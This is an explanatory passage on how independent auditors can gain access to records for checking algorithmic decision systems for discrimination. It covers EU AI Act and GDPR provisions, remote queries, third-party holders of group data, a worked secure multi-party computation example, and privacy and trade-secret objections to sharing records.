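The EU's AI Act covers many more decision systems. It classes most systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or assess claims for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 74, national market surveillance authorities can access a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developer used to train and test it. They can demand the source code only if the documentation, data and tests are not enough to show whether the system complies.

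These powers could help a regulator find a faulty choice of outcome, such as the hospital algorithm's use of costs. But development data do not show how the system later treated people, so the regulator also needs the system's logs, which the Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatically. The logs may not include people's race or what happened to them afterwards.

Article 77 separately allows bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to demand any documentation the Act requires. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether a system discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

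The Act also addresses the lack of group data. Article 10(5) allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as race or health, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Synthetic records performed so poorly in the simulation by Zaccour and colleagues that developers may often be able to show this. But developers must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give anyone else access to it. The exception therefore helps developers test their own systems but does not help outside auditors check the results.

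Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The current starting date can be checked in the Act's consolidated text.

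Independent researchers have none of these powers. Ausloos and de Souza (2025), in *The Many Faces of Data Access*, observe that such researchers have at most a marginal role in the EU's new data laws. They add that the growing number of laws can overwhelm groups with few resources, even if the laws are meant to help them.

### What the GDPR forbids and requires

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not prohibit audits that use personal data. Auditees often cite its principle of data minimisation when they remove fields from a file, but Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. A file with no outcomes is not adequate for an audit of error rates. The auditor and the auditee therefore have to agree on the audit's question before they can decide which fields are necessary.

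Auditors also need a legal basis for using the data, and the rules are stricter for data on race, health, religion and some other subjects. For these data, the person's explicit consent can be enough, as can a law that permits the use for research or substantial public interest. Sex and age are not subject to these stricter rules, so disparities by sex or age are legally easier to study than disparities by race.

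An independent auditor cannot use the GDPR to demand other people's records. But Article 15 gives everyone the right to a copy of their own data, normally within a month and free of charge. The Uber study pooled records that drivers had obtained through the equivalent British right. Volunteers can also state their race or sex, which gives the auditor group labels the company may not have. But volunteers are rarely a random sample, and their records do not show how the company treated people who did not take part.

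This route may become harder to use. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than protecting personal data. The effect on audits would depend largely on whether courts considered pooled requests made for an audit to be an abuse.

### Analysing records without taking them away

An auditor does not always have to receive a copy of the records. Four arrangements allow analysis without one:

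| Arrangement | What the auditor can calculate | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research room | Almost anything, within the room's rules on software and results | The records, from everyone outside the room | The auditee to supply complete records, and the auditor not to misuse them |
| Remote queries | Any statistic the auditee approves | Individual records, from the auditor | The auditee to run the auditor's code on the real, complete data |
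| Third party that holds group data | Gaps and error rates, from agreed totals | Each person's group, from the auditee, and individual records, from the auditor | The third party to link the data correctly and keep them safe, and the auditee to supply true decisions |
| Secure multi-party computation | Totals agreed in advance | Each party's records, from all the others | Each party to enter true data, and the parties not to collude |

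**Secure research rooms** can be physical or virtual. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used one when its staff analysed childcare benefit records on the tax authority's laptops. Auditors in these rooms can read individual records, so they can notice oddities, try new comparisons and correct mistakes. The auditee can also watch them work. Meta and TikTok impose more controls. Researchers often need approval for their code and cannot take results out until someone has reviewed them. A reviewer from an independent body could protect privacy just as well without letting the auditee block awkward findings.

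**Remote queries** let an auditor analyze records without seeing them. The auditee provides made-up data in the same format as the real data, so the auditor can write and test the code for an analysis. After the auditee checks that the code will not disclose personal data, it runs on the real records, and the auditor receives only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for remote queries, tried the method with LinkedIn and Dailymotion to let outside researchers study the platforms' recommendation systems.

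Approving each query separately is not enough to protect people. Suppose an auditor asks how many of 101 applicants the system selected, and the answer is 40. The auditor then asks the same question about everyone except the one applicant over 60, and the answer is 39. Neither total identifies anyone, but together they reveal that the system selected the applicant over 60. The auditee therefore has to keep track of earlier answers, refuse questions about very small groups, or add noise to its answers.

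The auditor also cannot see whether the code ran on all the records. The auditor could ask the auditee to publish a digest of the file before any queries, as in an oblivious audit. This would stop the auditee from changing the file later, but would not show that the file was complete.

**A third party that holds group data** can help when the auditee does not or should not know people's race. Statistics Netherlands did this in the audit of student grants. This works well in countries where a public body already holds reliable data on origin and can match people by a national number. Elsewhere, the third party might have to match people by name and address. Wrong matches usually shrink the measured gap between groups, as random errors in guessed race do.

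**Secure multi-party computation** avoids giving any one body the linked records. Suppose a lender knows whom it approved and a statistics office knows who belongs to group A. They want to count the approved members of A without showing each other their data. For each applicant, let x be 1 if the lender approved them and y be 1 if they belong to A, and 0 otherwise. The product x × y is 1 only for approved members of A, so the two parties need the sum of these products. One method uses a helper who sees neither party's data:

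1. The helper picks two random numbers, a and b, and splits their product into two random parts, r and s, so that r + s = a × b. It gives a and r to the lender, and b and s to the office.
2. The lender sends x + a to the office, and the office sends y + b to the lender. The random numbers hide x and y.
3. The lender calculates r − a × (y + b), and the office calculates s + y × (x + a).
4. They repeat this with new random numbers for every applicant. Each party adds up its own results, and only these two sums go to the auditor.

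For each applicant, the lender's and the office's results add up to x × y, because all the other terms cancel. For example, if an approved member of A has a = 7 and b = 4, and only the last digit of every number is kept, the product of 7 and 4 counts as 8, which the helper can split into r = 5 and s = 3. The lender receives 1 + 4 = 5 and calculates 5 − 7 × 5 = −30, which counts as 0. The office receives 1 + 7 = 8 and calculates 3 + 1 × 8 = 11, which counts as 1. The two results add up to 1, but neither alone reveals anything about the applicant. Real systems work the same way with much larger numbers, so that the totals fit.

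Suppose the lender had 1,000 applicants, 500 from A and 500 from B, and approved 520 in all. If the auditor learns that 300 of the approved applicants were from A, the approval rates are 300 ÷ 500 = 60% in A and 220 ÷ 500 = 44% in B. The auditor can calculate the gap without anyone having seen a list of applicants by race.

If the parties follow the steps, the method guarantees that they calculate the total from the data they entered, but not that the data are true. If a lender enters false approvals, the total will be false, and the auditor has no records to check. The parties must also first match their lists so that their applicants are in the same order. This matching can reveal to the office who applied for a loan unless they use further cryptography. In Boston, a partnership between the city and local employers has used this kind of computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without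 any employer disclosing its own figures.

### Objections to sharing records

There are serious privacy reasons to refuse auditors access. Applicants give an employer their details to get a job, not to take part in a study. A leak that linked their race or health to a rejection could harm them for years. Removing names offers little protection if age, job and application date are enough to identify someone. Members of small minorities are the easiest to identify, although they are often the people an audit is supposed to protect. An organisation that starts collecting data on ethnicity also gains a new means of discriminating.

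Some of this risk is avoidable. The organisation already holds most of the records, so analysing them on its own computers need not create another copy. A third party can hold the ethnicity data so that the organisation does not receive it. The auditor can also work with a random sample instead of the full file.

Sampling doesn't help with very small groups. An auditor may need every member's record and still not reach a clear result, so these people face the greatest privacy risk even though their records provide the least information. Combining several years of data or investigating individual complaints may then be better than releasing more detailed records.

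Companies can make an equally strong argument about trade secrets. A leak cannot be undone, and an auditor may also work for a competitor. Records that contain a model's inputs show what the company has found useful for predicting behaviour, which makes the model easier to copy and game. Cen and Alur point out that even EU regulators have to keep their use of personal data necessary and proportionate, so the company can reasonably ask why a private auditor should see more.

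The answer depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor measuring a gap in selection or error rates needs data on decisions, groups and outcomes, but not the code or the list of inputs. The company therefore has a weak argument against sharing that data, and a stronger one against sharing every input or allowing unlimited queries. A contract can cover some of the remaining risk, as one did when pymetrics shared its applicants' records.

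In the EU, a company also cannot decide alone that a trade secret outweighs someone's right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a company that relies on a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling protects people who ask about decisions made about them, and an independent auditor cannot invoke it for them without their authorization.
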